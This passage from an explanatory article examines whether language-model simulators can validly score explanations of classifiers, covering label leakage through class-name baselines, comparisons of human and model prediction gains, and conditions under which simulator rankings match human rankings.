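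On film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the classifier's only 45% to 53% of the time. But with no information beyond the class names, they labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. They were labeling the reviews directly instead of predicting the classifier's answers.

Even a very poor explanation did not lower the score. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the main concept that singular value decomposition found for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class. The sparse autoencoder's concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted towards it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

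Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task, although they accept that similar answers don't prove that the explanations went unused. Explicit instructions to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator's own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

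### An explanation that gives away the label

Hiding the class names was supposed to prevent this shortcut. To test whether it did, the replication included a baseline whose only concepts were the class names. With real names in the prompt, this baseline scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. With anonymous names, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and outperformed every concept method, including the next best, the sparse autoencoder, by 0.022.

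Suppose that the three occupations appear as Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, and the simulator has been given no example decisions. From the biography of someone who fits crowns and fillings, it can identify a dentist, but it has no information about which label stands for dentists, so it has a one-in-three chance of being right. The baseline then supplies the "explanation" that Class_1 goes with the concept "dentist". The simulator now answers Class_1, which is right whenever the classifier also identifies the person as a dentist.

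The baseline would give the same explanation for a classifier that looks for words about teeth and one that looks for Indian place names. If most of the dentists in the test come from India, the simulator could score well on both classifiers, and the scores would not show that the second would fail on a dentist from Paris.

Concepts extracted from the classifier can leak the label in the same way. Hiding the word "dentist" wouldn't prevent this, because "dentistry" and "teeth" identify Class_1 almost as clearly. The original ConSim ranking may therefore partly reflect how clearly each method's words reveal the class. The replication can't show how much, since a real concept may both reveal the label and describe what the classifier responds to.

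### Which problems would better tests remove?

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, which weakens the first shortcut. If the classifier mislabels 80% of the texts, a simulator that labels everything correctly scores 20%. For the coffee classifier, the test would need plenty of recordings of someone opening a jam jar. With only two classes, however, a simulator could score 80% by always giving the wrong label, so testers should also report the score of that strategy.

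They also want every test with anonymous names to include the class-name baseline, which detects leaks but doesn't prevent them. A method that beats the baseline has probably given the simulator information beyond the label. None of the concept methods in the replication beat the baseline.

The researchers also recommend using several simulators, preferably better ones. That guards against the quirks of a single model, such as Llama's poor results, but not against a shortcut that all the models take. Three of the simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Better models may rely on the shortcut more, because they are better at the original task. The replication used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't show what larger ones would do. More repetitions, which the researchers also recommend, make a score more precise but don't change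 what it measures.

The most promising recommendation is to use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. The artificial curves in the study by Baer and colleagues are a good example, since nothing outside the experiment links a peak to class A.

Another control would be to give the simulator an explanation of a different model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with language models that answered questions about a passage. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning on one question improved a simulator's predictions of Llama's answers to other questions by 24.0 percentage points, and its predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Some of that may reflect habits the models share, but much of it probably came from help with the passage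 itself.

### People and language models on the same task

The closest comparison with people is in another paper by the same two researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and how GPT-4 had answered it, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, did the same task.

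People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, although some of that may come from seeing the questions a second time. Among the judges, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

These gains aren't directly comparable because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Explanations made the judges decline less often, which alone raised their scores. Giving half a point for each refusal, as random guessing would earn, makes the comparison fairer. The table applies this adjustment to follow-up questions written by GPT-4, using the judges' results with step-by-step explanations.

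| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5, as scored | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, half a point per refusal | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, as scored | 66% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1, half a point per refusal | 78% | 85% |

The correction halves the judges' gains to 16 and 7 points, which is still more than the 1 point people gained. Some of the remaining difference may be because people answered only a sample of the questions and saw two kinds of explanation.

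People and judges agree that explanations help on average, but they often disagree on individual questions. They gave the same yes-or-no answer 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while random answers would match 50% of the time. The judges were therefore poor predictors of which questions a person would get wrong. The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer.

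### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Researchers often need only to know which of two explanations is better. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, explain when a simulator can tell them. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\mu_H(i)+\epsilon(i)$ the simulator's. The simulator is certain to rank two explanations in the same order as people if

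$$|\epsilon(i)-\epsilon(j)|<|\mu_H(i)-\mu_H(j)|$$

A simulator that scores 20 points too high with both explanations still ranks them correctly. In the table above, GPT-4.1's corrected gain is 6 points larger than people's, which is only 1 point. The condition therefore fails, and the order is right only because the error favours the explanation. An error of the same size in the other direction would have reversed the order.

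Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five published human studies. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the human results was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. The models were more likely to reproduce large human differences than small ones, as the formula suggests. On one text-classification task, the models did so well without explanations that adding them could improve performance only slightly.

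The correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those correlate with the correct order at 0.5 or more. None of the five studies tested concept explanations.

### From a simulator to a reader

If an explanation scores higher than no explanation, the class-name baseline, and an explanation of a different classifier, its text probably contains information specific to the classifier that a language model can use. Few explanations have passed such a test. A low score is harder to interpret, because the text may contain that information and the simulator may have relied on its own answer instead.

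Neither result shows what a person would take from the explanation. A simulator doesn't get tired when reading a long list of concepts, whereas the participants of Ramaswamy and colleagues missed many of the concepts in a list of 32. The simulator also receives the concepts as words, so it skips the step of recognising them in a picture or a signal. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants failed at that step, even with the right part of the curve highlighted. The autointerpretability score has the same limitation when it uses captions instead of images.

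Language models also behave differently from people in other tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones on the same tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, and often gave more favourable ratings.

Simulators are more useful for deciding what to test on people. A developer with twenty versions of an explanation for the coffee classifier could use a simulator to find the few that seem to convey something about jar lids. Volunteers could then study these and predict the label for a recording of someone opening a jam jar.
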